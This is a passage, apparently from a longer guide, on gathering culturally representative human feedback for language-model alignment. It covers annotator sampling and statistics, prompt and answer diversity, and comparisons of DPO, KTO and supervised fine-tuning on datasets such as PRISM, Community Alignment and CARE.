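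Outsiders cannot check whether later pools of annotators are broader. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) audited public documents about six families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic had published the demographics of their early annotators. Anthropic's all worked in the United States, and 68 percent were White. But OpenAI had disclosed nothing about how it chose annotators for GPT-4 and its successors.

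### PRISM

Researchers led from Oxford deliberately moved away from such pools when they collected the PRISM dataset in late 2023. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes how they recruited 1,500 English-speaking people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online research. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. For the United Kingdom and the United States, the team recruited a sample of 300 people in each country, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Prolific could not provide matched samples elsewhere, and most of its other workers live in Europe and North America. The team therefore ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas that gave each region of the world a similar share.

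Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they thought AI should behave. They were then asked to hold six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something people around them disagreed about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the model rated highest. 1,396 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

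Model rankings differed by participants' region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, the smallest Llama 2 model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral's model ranked seven places higher in Africa. However, the order of the top ten models also changed when 100 participants were drawn at random, so some of these regional differences may be due to chance. Differences between individuals were clearer. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked whether God exists, but they disagreed about the answers. In the American sample, the most popular model was people's first choice only 45 percent of the times they saw it, usually alongside three others.

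Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Groups of 10 or 20 picked a poorly liked model more often than groups of 100 did. When 100 white Americans chose instead of a representative 100, people who were not white were worse off. The average rating across the whole American sample was still higher, so a developer who checked only that average would have preferred the all-white group.

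PRISM's participants are still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and they all speak English. Its results for Africa describe English speakers from Africa who take part in paid online studies. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so regional differences can reflect what people asked as well as how they judged the answers.

### How much a country explains

Saakyan and colleagues looked for other safety datasets that recorded both the demographics and the origins of their annotators. They found eight among 1,062 candidates, including PRISM. They assigned each annotator to a cultural zone on the Inglehart–Welzel map and estimated how much of the difference between annotators the zones explained. The average was about 5 percent, much the same as for age, gender and ethnicity together, and the figure for PRISM was 1.4 percent. The highest figure, 18 percent, comes from a dataset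 in which each culture rated its own set of images, so differences between the images may account for part of it.

These percentages describe how strict or lenient a person is in general. Even when they are small, groups can split sharply over particular items, as Saakyan and colleagues also found. In most of the datasets, about one item in ten was probably unsafe according to the majority in only one quarter of the map, so a developer who had left those people out would have passed it as safe. One example is a message congratulating Uganda on "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 annotators from secular countries that prize self-expression called it harmful, compared with one of five from secular countries that put security first. Five people is a very small sample, and with a stricter statistical cut-off the share of such items drops to about 3 percent.

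Within a country, age may matter more than political affiliation or ethnicity, the categories developers usually worry about. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. A model's rank differed by an average of 2.8 places between age groups, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells samples of this kind. The finding is still useful for recruitment, because a national pool of people in their twenties will misjudge what their parents want.

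By contrast, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which had ten people judge each of a large set of everyday dilemmas, found that all the demographic groups favoured a given trait about equally often. However, groups with equal averages can still make opposite choices on individual dilemmas, and the paper itself recommends recruiting from a wider range of cultures.

### How many people are enough

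Suppose that 30 percent of a country's people would want the religious reply to the bereaved user, and a developer wants an estimate within 3 percentage points. For a simple random sample, the number of people needed is

$$n=\frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.3\times 0.7}{0.03^2}\approx 896$$

where *p* is the share, *e* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95 percent confidence. The size of the country hardly matters, so 900 people serve as well for India as for Estonia. With 300 people, as in PRISM's national samples, the margin is about 5 points. A sample of 900 would include only about 27 members of a minority that makes up 3 percent of the country, and the margin for them alone would be 17 points. To hear from such a group, the developer has to recruit extra members and then give each one less weight in the national total.

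Feedback projects usually count judgements, which makes them look larger than they are. One person's judgements resemble each other, so the twentieth adds less than the first. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, used in planning its own ratings:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the intra-person correlation, the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people. If each annotator gives 26 judgements and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 25 × 0.1 = 3.5. Dividing the total number of judgements by 3.5 gives the number of independent judgements that would carry the same information. The table compares different numbers of people sharing the same 26,000 judgements.

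| People | Judgements each | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 650 | 65.9 | about 390 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 3.5 | about 7,400 |
| 2,000 | 13 | 2.2 | about 11,800 |

A pool the size of InstructGPT's gives only a rough picture of a population, however long its members work. With ρ at 0.1, one person's judgements can never count for more than ten independent ones. People tend to be consistent on religion, so ρ could well be higher there, and at 0.3 the 1,000 people in the middle row would supply the equivalent of only about 3,100 independent judgements. This calculation applies to estimating what a population thinks, but extra judgements from the same person still help to train a reward model, because they cover more prompts.

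Tests of models have the same problem. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reanalysed DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that many people had rated for safety. Once the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across conversations, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100 on one measure.

Many national projects work with far fewer people. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) defined Sri Lanka's values from 205 responses to an online survey. They kept 40 of 51 candidate values, each endorsed by more than half the respondents, and used them to build about 150,000 English training examples. They calculated their margins of error at 85 percent confidence. For a random sample of that size, the margin is about 5 points at that level and 7 at the usual 95 percent, so a value with 54 percent support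 could be a minority view. The survey was available in Sinhala, Tamil and English, but the training data is only in Sinhala and English, so Tamil speakers helped define the values without getting a model trained in their language.

All these margins apply only if respondents are selected at random. If a survey reaches mostly graduates in Colombo, collecting ten times as many responses the same way will estimate those graduates' views more precisely but won't correct for the people the survey underrepresents.

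### What to ask them

A developer can translate one set of instructions for every country or have local people write their own. Translation keeps the countries comparable, but a word such as "appropriate" may come out as "suitable" in one language and "decent" in another. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that even within one language, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. Each can apply her own meaning consistently, so repeating the question will not expose the problem, but interviewing a few annotators in each language about what they understood can.

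The questions "which answer do you prefer?" and "which answer is proper here?" also produce different data. A secular woman in a devout town may prefer a secular condolence but know that a religious one is expected. Her first answer helps show how tastes vary, and her second describes the local norm. People can be wrong about the norm, though. In a 2020 study, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. A model trained on what those men thought others found proper would have given answers supporting a rule that most of them rejected. It is safer to ask both questions and record the answers separately.

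Coyne adds that the question should match the annotators' role. Annotators who are reporting on other people's views can be asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", while those who are deciding how the system should behave can be asked "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" The role also affects quality control, because low agreement is a warning sign when annotators are applying a company's policy but is expected when they represent a divided public. In the second case, dismissing annotators who often disagree would remove the people the developer set out to include. Telling annotators what their answers are for can also change the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites research in which people overrode their own judgement to teach a system the norms they thought it should have.

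The format of the feedback matters. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people scored answers separately and also ranked them in pairs, and the two methods disagreed on 58 percent of comparisons. Developers can turn ratings into rankings later, whereas rankings do not show whether the winner was good or merely less bad. But one person's 70 may be another's 50, which is a serious drawback when comparing countries. A ranking that also records how strong the preference is avoids some of these problems. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices after three days. They picked the same side 73.9 percent of the time when they had first said "much better", and 58.6 percent when they had said "slightly better".

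Annotators' written reasons help explain their choices. A vote against the religious reply could mean that the annotator dislikes religion in a chatbot, or that the reply quoted the wrong scripture. In the study of 19 countries described in the previous section, OpenAI also had participants propose and rate criteria for what a good answer to each prompt should do or avoid, so the data includes some of the reasoning behind the rankings.

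To tell disagreement from error, a developer needs several people to judge the same item and some of them to judge it twice. If two people give different answers and each repeats her answer a week later, they disagree, but if neither can, they may have no opinion to record. In PRISM, which happened to contain some repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated, and in 20 percent of them the scores were at least 15 points apart. That gap is small on a slider without numbers, so the result doesn't show that a fifth of preferences are meaningless. But one participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100, and those scores can't all reflect a real opinion of a greeting.

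Such noise can also skew ratings in one direction. In a second dataset, on harmful requests, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. If annotators in one country are less consistent because they work faster or in their third language, their culture could look more tolerant than it is.

Collecting several ratings for every item is expensive. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items that are likely to divide people and fewer to the rest. Software is only moderately good at predicting which items will divide people, and it tends to underestimate disagreement on items where people take opposite sides. A small pilot with people from each group is a useful check on these predictions.

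### Where to find annotators and what to pay them

Survey companies keep panels of people who have agreed to answer questions. For the best panels, companies recruit from randomly chosen addresses and lend a device to members who are offline, but few countries have such a panel. Most panels consist of volunteers whom the company matches to the census, which corrects for age and region but not for other differences between people who join panels and people who don't. The survey of five countries by Zhang and colleagues used panels of this general kind.

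Crowd platforms such as Prolific are quicker and cheaper, but they have few participants outside rich countries, and developers worry that software is now answering in place of people. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that escaped detection 99.8 percent of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, but this doesn't show how often such agents are used. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, reports that his company tested 5,200 participants on ten platforms and that, on every platform except Mechanical Turk, at most 1 percent looked like AI agents. Prolific has an obvious interest in the answer, and an agent as good as Westwood's would have passed its checks. An outside specialist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* called Prolific's work rigorous but thought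 organized fraud by humans was the broader problem.

Fraud is especially damaging to a national sample. If a study pays Americans more, people elsewhere have a reason to pose as Americans, and their answers are then counted as American values. Genuine participants may also use a chatbot to do the work. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review in a psychology journal, puts reported use of language models in text-heavy crowd work at close to a third. The reasons participants write for their answers are most exposed to this, and a developer who collects them carelessly may be training a model on text about Sri Lankan manners that another model wrote.

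Community organizations can reach people who aren't listed on any platform. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered about 300 hours of recorded Māori speech in ten days by appealing to its own community. People took part because they trusted the organizer. Relying on that trust also skews the sample, since a mosque or a women's centre brings in people who already feel at home there. Small teams of native speakers, like the one behind *CARE*, know the culture well but are also a skewed sample, because they are often students or colleagues of the researchers.

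Product users cost almost nothing to recruit and ask real questions, but they are whoever happened to sign up. Many of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers on a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI's employees and spread through their contacts. This self-selection may affect how models are rated. GPT models ranked markedly lower in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, a public website where volunteers vote on models, though the Arena's users also asked more technical questions.

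PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. At that rate, 900 people cost under £10,000 before the platform's fee, so cost seldom justifies a tiny sample in a country where a platform operates. But £9 was below the British minimum wage for most adults, which was then £10.42. The minimum did not apply because participants are not employees. Petrova and colleagues paid the same rate about two years later, after the minimum had passed £12.

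When annotators are recruited in several countries, any choice of pay rate affects who signs up. *CuBEs* (2026), a test of models' behaviour in 12 cultures, paid each annotator the platform's usual local rate, $13 an hour in the United States. Local rates keep the job about equally attractive everywhere, but people earn different amounts for the same work, and those in lower-paid countries have a reason to lie about where they live. A single high rate removes that reason, but in a poor country it may draw graduates away from better jobs, leaving fewer places for everyone else.

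Working conditions affect the data as well as the annotators. Paying by the task rewards haste, as Anthropic found. The *WebGPT* contractors instead earned an hourly wage, had a paid trial and answered a survey about job satisfaction. Annotators who judge hateful or violent answers also need the right to skip items and access to counselling. In 2023, Kenyan workers who had been paid less than $2 an hour to label abusive text for an OpenAI contractor told Time magazine that the material had left them distressed. Annotators from persecuted minorities are more exposed to such harm than others, because developers most need their judgement on the answers that insult them.

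## Choosing the questions and answers people compare

Annotators can choose only among the answers that a developer shows them. Suppose a developer recruits a perfectly representative group in a devout town and shows everyone four replies to the user struggling with a loss. If all four are secular, a woman who wanted to hear about God will still pick one, perhaps the warmest. The preference pairs then record that she likes warmth. DPO makes one secular reply more likely than another, and the developer can't learn from the data that she liked none of them. Recruiting more annotators doesn't help, because they would see the same four replies.

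Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word, and so how much the answers vary. The candidates will include a religious answer, for example, only if the model gives one reasonably often.

### How alike the answers are

Answers from different companies' models can be very similar, so using several models may not give people much variety to compare. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended prompts, 50 times each, and used software to score how close the answers were in meaning. Answers to the same prompt from different models were 71 to 82 percent similar on average, while answers paired at random scored between 10 and 20 percent. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller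 group of answers compared it to a weaver. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases. The cause is unclear, but Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share sources of data or train on text that other models wrote.

Similarity scores of this kind are a poor measure of values, since a religious and a secular condolence might score as very similar. Zhang and colleagues measured values directly in the study behind Meta's Community Alignment dataset.

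### What people in five countries chose

The researchers first ran a pilot with about 200 people in each of the five countries, who judged ready-made answers and wrote their own. The two value dimensions from the Inglehart–Welzel map divided people more than the other two considered. The polling company YouGov then recruited 3,000 adults in each country, matched to the population by age, gender, education and region.

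The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for productivity tips. Each person saw 20 of them, with four answers to each. Two answers took opposite ends of a value dimension, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the ordinary answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Llama also drafted the first three, and the researchers picked drafts that were clearly different but equally plausible. Professionals translated everything into the local languages, and Indian participants could choose Hindi or English.

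People within each country differed widely, but in much the same way from one country to the next. Scores centred on the balanced answers, with a substantial share of people in each corner of the map. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was because the prompts were everyday ones. These dimensions do separate countries in the World Values Survey, which includes questions about God, abortion and national pride. A developer who wants to learn how its country differs from others may have to ask about such subjects.

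The researchers then had 21 models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answer the same prompts freely. An AI judge built on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and decided which way it leaned. In English, nearly all the models' scores clustered in the corner of the map for secular-rational and self-expression values. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41 percent of people scored at least that high on both.

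In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way, but less uniformly. In Hindi, some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. When asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, the small Llama 3.1 8B wrote in English about inclusivity and civic engagement, while in Hindi it stressed that the information is free, neutral and saves time. A chatbot may therefore express different values to an Indian who writes in English than to a neighbour who writes in Hindi.

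On the hand-built answers, the judge was right 80 to 84 percent of the time about traditional and secular values, and 88 to 91 percent about survival and self-expression. It probably did worse on ordinary answers, because the researchers had picked the hand-built ones for being distinct. Errors of that size make small differences between models unreliable, but they could produce the whole cluster only if they all ran in the same direction. They are also unlikely to explain the Hindi result, because the judge was about as accurate in Hindi as in English.

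A bigger weakness of the 41 percent figure is that it leaves out every choice of Llama's ordinary answer, which Americans picked 61 percent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. The researchers excluded these choices because the ordinary answer was usually secular or self-expressive, so counting it would have given people two answers of that kind and only one of the opposite kind. However, if people had picked at random, each answer would have got 25 percent. Many people evidently liked the ordinary answer, and the gap between people and models is smaller than the figure suggests, especially in the United States. But the gap doesn't disappear when those choices are included. A significant share of people in every country still leaned towards survival values, and the spread between traditional and secular values remained balanced.

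### Asking one model for four different answers

In the usual method, the developer sends a prompt to the model four times, and the model writes each answer without access to the others. All four then tend to resemble the answer it is most likely to give. Zhang and colleagues instead send the prompt once, with the added instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes the four answers in sequence in a single text, with a marker before each. Because the text already contains the first answer when the model writes the second, the instruction makes a repeat unlikely. Software then splits the text at the markers and shows the annotator four separate answers. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

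One of the prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o, sampled four times in the usual way, began every answer with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new instruction, one answer said that life isn't all about productivity, another offered to talk through the task, and a third suggested working on it for five minutes first.

Averaged over the models, a set of four ordinary answers included at least one traditional answer 15 percent of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30 percent of the time. The new instruction raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent, although it mentioned neither value. A simple formula shows how hard it would be to get the same result by sampling more. If each answer independently has a probability *p* of being traditional, the chance that a set of *n* answers includes at least one is

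$$\text{coverage}=1-(1-p)^n$$

If four answers give 15 percent coverage, *p* is about 4 percent. To reach 60 percent, the developer would need about 23 answers per prompt, far more than an annotator will read. The true number is higher because *p* varies between prompts, and on some of them the model almost never gives a traditional answer.

Even with the new instruction, 40 percent of the sets had no traditional answer. A developer could get the missing answers by naming the values it wants, but it would then decide in advance which values matter in that society.

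### What training learned from each kind of set

To test whether varied answers improve training, Zhang and colleagues took about 5,500 prompts from PRISM and paired them with three kinds of candidate answers: ordinary answers from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers Llama gave when told to vary them. An AI judge replaced the annotators and always chose by the same value, for instance by picking the most traditional answer in each set. Because the researchers knew this value, they could check whether the trained model had learned it.

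They tuned two Llama models in four ways: prompting with ten examples of the judge's choices, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, DPO on preference pairs, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The same judge then compared each tuned model with its original on 608 new prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the tuned model won, averaged over the four values and both models, where 50 means no change.

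| Method | Ordinary answers, one model | Ordinary answers, 21 models | Varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| DPO | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| GRPO | 53% | 56% | 75% |

Asking a single model for varied answers improved results much more than using 21 models, which added little over using one. When DPO targeted traditional values, the win rate rose from about 49 percent with one model's ordinary answers to 81 percent with varied ones. Gains were smallest for secular-rational values, which the models already favoured. Varied answers beat both alternatives in all but one case. When prompted towards survival values, the smaller model still lost to its original version 57 percent of the time.

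The GRPO results are harder to interpret because the penalty for straying from the reference model varied between runs. Models trained on ordinary answers tended to collapse into refusals, and some replied "no" to almost everything, so the researchers raised the penalty, in one case to eight times the one used with varied answers. The higher penalty may account for part of the difference in results. But nearly all the DPO runs used the same penalty, and the difference there was at least as large.

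One judge both labelled the answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn a given taste from varied answers, not that people who hold the value would recognize it in the model's answers. One model tuned towards secular-rational values began its answer about organic food with "From a Scientific Perspective" and blamed the debate on "misinformation and emotional appeals". Many secular people would not put it that way. A model's attempt at a traditional condolence could be just as crude, perhaps a small sermon for a mourner who wanted a simple blessing. If she rejects it, the developer may conclude that she prefers secular replies.

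Local people could reduce this risk by writing or correcting some of the candidates. Annotators could also reject all four and say what they wanted instead, as participants in the pilot did. The experiment covered only two dimensions of value, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weaker for the remedy than for the problem.

### The Community Alignment dataset

The researchers used the new method to collect Community Alignment, which is free to download and has 233,319 comparisons, while PRISM has about 27,000. In each Community Alignment comparison, an annotator chose one of four answers, which yields three preference pairs. The 3,603 annotators came from the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three varied answers and one ordinary one. In later turns, all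 four were varied. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44 percent of the comparisons. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, which lets researchers see how opinion divides.

The instructions told annotators to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. Recruitment fell short of the plan, even with pay of $28 to $90 an hour. Men made up 69 percent of the Indian annotators, and people over 55 often needed help by video call. Annotators had to read the instructions and write their reasons in English, so the Hindi data comes only from people who also know some English. Zhang and colleagues picked a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

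The choice of shared prompts is a more serious problem for studying values. Llama wrote them from a list of topics, with instructions to avoid politics, human rights, and physical and mental health. These instructions would probably have excluded the bereaved user's message. Annotators also wrote their own prompts about religion, family or anything else that mattered to them, but those lack the ten or more judgements that make the shared prompts useful for studying disagreement.

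*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a later study of the data by other researchers, checked whether annotators had simply rewarded answers that agreed with the user. In 3,144 English comparisons, the chosen answer was the single most agreeable one only 4.8 percent of the time, partly because many answers tied. Comparing the chosen answer with each rejected one is more informative. The chosen answer was more agreeable in 16.5 percent of these pairs and less agreeable in 15.7 percent, so agreement with the user evidently had little effect on the choices.

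Community Alignment did less well as a source of national values. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on it and compared the model's answers with national profiles from GLOBE, a study of managers' cultural values in 62 societies. Training improved the fit moderately for India and not at all for Brazil. Agarwal and colleagues, who were presenting a rival dataset, argue that Community Alignment mostly records preferences between generic answers and does not isolate the values behind them. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives this some support. If values differ little between countries on everyday prompts, a model trained on Brazilians' choices will mostly learn what people like everywhere.

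### Where the questions come from

Logs of real conversations show what people ask when nobody has told them to represent their culture. The Allen Institute for AI collected the best-known public log, WildChat, by offering free chatbots to people who agreed to share their conversations. According to *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), 53 percent of its prompts are in English, 13 percent in Chinese and 12 percent in Russian. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that WildChat's users are probably more technical than average. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excluded all conversations from September 2024 onwards to avoid large numbers of automated prompts. Selecting one country's conversations doesn't remove these biases. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat and found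 that most were about work.

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT records. In every country, more than half of the conversations were personal. Religion stood out as a theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's standard list of 24 topics hides this theme because questions about religious practice fall under "Practical Guidance", along with questions about symptoms. A developer who sampled evenly from those topics could easily miss questions about religion.

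In India, 89 percent of the conversations in which people gave the model a task were in English, but only 69 percent of those in which they expressed feelings or reflections. A developer who kept only the English conversations would lose many of the most personal ones. The donors were online gig workers, and in India and Pakistan about three-quarters were men. No log includes people who don't use chatbots, or questions that users have stopped asking because the answers were poor.

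People who live in a country can write the missing questions. For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a model to label which prompts in several datasets had cultural content. The share was 68 percent in Aya, which a worldwide community of volunteers wrote, 50 percent in PRISM, 24 percent in a collection of user-submitted chats, and 18 percent in UltraFeedback, a standard dataset for preference training. These figures are rough, since human labellers often disagreed about what counted as cultural. Much of the cultural content was factual. For example, an Aya prompt about the importance of the festival Baisakh Purnima tests cultural knowledge and has little to do with values. People writing prompts for a researcher may also avoid embarrassing questions they would type in private.

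Translating English prompts is cheap and lets a developer ask everyone the same questions, so that differences in the choices come from the people and not the questions. But the questions are still ones English speakers ask. Zhang and colleagues had to drop a few, such as how to get a good score on the SAT, an American university entrance test. A translated list is also unlikely to include questions English speakers rarely ask, such as how to address a husband's elder brother.

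Sahu and colleagues found that translating data without adapting it adds no cultural diversity, and that filtering for cultural examples didn't solve the problem. They selected the 475,000 cultural examples in a largely translated dataset and trained a small model further on them. The model's score on a test of social norms rose by 0.2 points, while its mathematics score fell by 5.

Posts about culture shock can reveal norms that locals follow without thinking. For *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) gathered descriptions of cultural behaviour from users' own stories, about 12,000 from TikTok and 11,000 from Reddit. But such posts often describe a society from the outside. One CultureBank prompt comes from a shy traveller who wants tips on approaching friendly Americans, advice few Americans would need. Newcomers also write about what surprised them in shops and on trains, but they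 seldom see how a family settles an inheritance.

A developer with a modest budget could start with prompts logged from local users, in every language they use. Residents from different groups could then rewrite these prompts and add what is missing. A small set of translated prompts would allow comparison with other countries. Before annotation begins, some of the residents who edited the prompts should check that each set of candidate answers includes at least one they would be glad to receive.

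## Training a model on one society's feedback

After collecting people's judgements, the developer has to choose a model to train, turn the judgements into training examples and pick a training method. It also has to decide how much the trained model may differ from the original and when to stop training. These choices can affect the result more than the feedback does. Most of the evidence in this section comes from three projects: CARE, which covers Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture; LKValues, which covers Sri Lanka; and LIVS, which tuned an image generator on the judgements of people in Montreal.

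### From ratings to preference pairs

CARE consists of 3,490 questions and about 31,700 answers rated by native speakers. Guo and colleagues took most of the questions from existing collections and removed those without cultural content, such as one about how many hearts an octopus has. They kept 457 of the 14,210 Arabic questions in Aya, the largest source. Few of the remaining questions were about manners or everyday habits, so native speakers who had lived abroad wrote 646 more, drawing on social media posts about culture shock.

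Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators then ranked nine models' answers to each question by how culturally appropriate they were, and scored each answer from 1 to 10. The Chinese and Arab annotators were university students, and the Japanese annotators were employed graduates who had lived abroad. To measure agreement, nine more people (four Chinese, one Arab and four Japanese) each rated the answers to 75 of the questions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arab and 0.92 for Japanese culture.

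These figures are very high for a matter of judgement, partly because the researchers excluded controversial questions, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are exaggerated. A typical question in the "opinion" category is whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, and the reference answer is that some do and many don't. For Arab culture, the figure also rests on three people representing more than 20 countries, so it can't show whether Moroccans and Iraqis would agree.

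Native speakers are also better judges of some questions than of others. They said they could answer at least 96 percent of the Chinese and Arab questions about social norms without looking anything up. For questions about particular dishes, places and works, they said this of 50 percent of the Chinese questions and 17 percent of the Japanese ones. Annotators need a reference work for such questions, or they may reward the answer that sounds most confident.

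Nine answers to one question could yield 36 preference pairs, but Guo and colleagues paired only the best answer with the worst. This keeps out the slight preferences that people often reverse when asked again. However, the two answers can differ in much more than culture. The nine models ranged from GPT-4o to the small Mistral-7B, so the worst answer may have been in clumsy Japanese, and training on that pair would teach fluency as well as manners. Besides removing ties and duplicates, a developer should therefore read a sample of pairs to see how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones.

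### The starting model

The researchers set aside 150 questions per culture for testing, which left 1,513 Chinese, 644 Arabic and 757 Japanese questions for training, each with one pair of answers. They used DPO to train four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). GPT-4o then scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with reference answers. Its scores correlated strongly with those of native speakers (0.93).

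| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 | 0.32 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 | 0.12 |

Every score rose. Guo and colleagues concluded that models with a stronger start gain more and that weak ones hardly improve, but their scores don't support this as a general rule. Across the twelve combinations of model and culture, the correlation between starting score and gain is only about 0.1. Mistral fits their conclusion, but Llama, the second-weakest model at the start, gained about twice as much as either of the strong models. Strong models have less room to improve on a ten-point scale, which may hide some of the benefit of a stronger start.

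A few hundred preference pairs probably can't teach a model about a culture that its training data barely covered, as with Mistral in Japanese. DPO makes some answers more likely relative to others, but if the training data never covered a custom, the model has no good answer for DPO to make more likely.

The clearest evidence on choosing a starting model comes from Swallow, a set of Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with continued pre-training on Japanese text. This pre-training raised Llama3.1-8B's score on the Japanese questions from 2.63 to 5.69. Training on CARE then added 0.32, which put the 8-billion-parameter model ahead of the ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama. Across the three families, the Japanese pre-training added between 1.1 and 3.1 points, and CARE added between 0.1 and 0.4. A developer with access to a good model in the local language should usually start from it, although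 the fine-tuned model will also inherit whatever values the starting model absorbed from its text.

Using a larger model may help more than training on feedback. Qwen2.5-72B, without any training on CARE, scored 8.61 on the Chinese questions, a full point above the tuned 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

### Choosing a training method

Guo and colleagues also compared several training methods on the same material. The averages below cover all four models and all three cultures.

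| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 4.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers | 3.69 |
| DPO | 4.57 |
| KTO | 4.62 |
| SimPO | 4.44 |

KTO is related to DPO but needs only a label of "good" or "bad" on each answer, which suits a project that collects a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from users. SimPO drops the reference model, which saves memory but removes the explicit penalty for moving away from that model. The differences between the three methods are too small to determine which to use, so a developer can choose the one that fits the form of its data.

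Supervised fine-tuning did worse than no training in seven of the twelve combinations. Qwen's score in Chinese, for example, fell from 7.29 to 5.40. The method has worked elsewhere, quickly changing models' stances in studies by Solaiman and Dennison and by Bhatia and colleagues. Here the researchers applied it to finished chatbots, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) at least 14 times as high as for DPO. Such large adjustments to copy a few hundred human answers may have weakened the models' existing ability to answer well.

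Supervised fine-tuning works better than DPO when the society wants an answer that the model almost never gives. Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO moves a model only part of the way towards a stance it is unlikely to express. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly on written examples of the missing answer. A developer could therefore start by fine-tuning on a small set of answers written by local people, then use DPO to make the preferred answers more likely among those the model can already produce.

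One advantage of RLHF over DPO is that its reward model can score new answers the model generates during training, while DPO learns only from answers the annotators saw. But the reward model first has to learn the society's preferences, and it starts with biases from its own pre-training. Judging by the experiments of Christian and colleagues, 1,500 preference pairs are far too few to override those biases, so DPO or KTO is the safer choice for a small national project.

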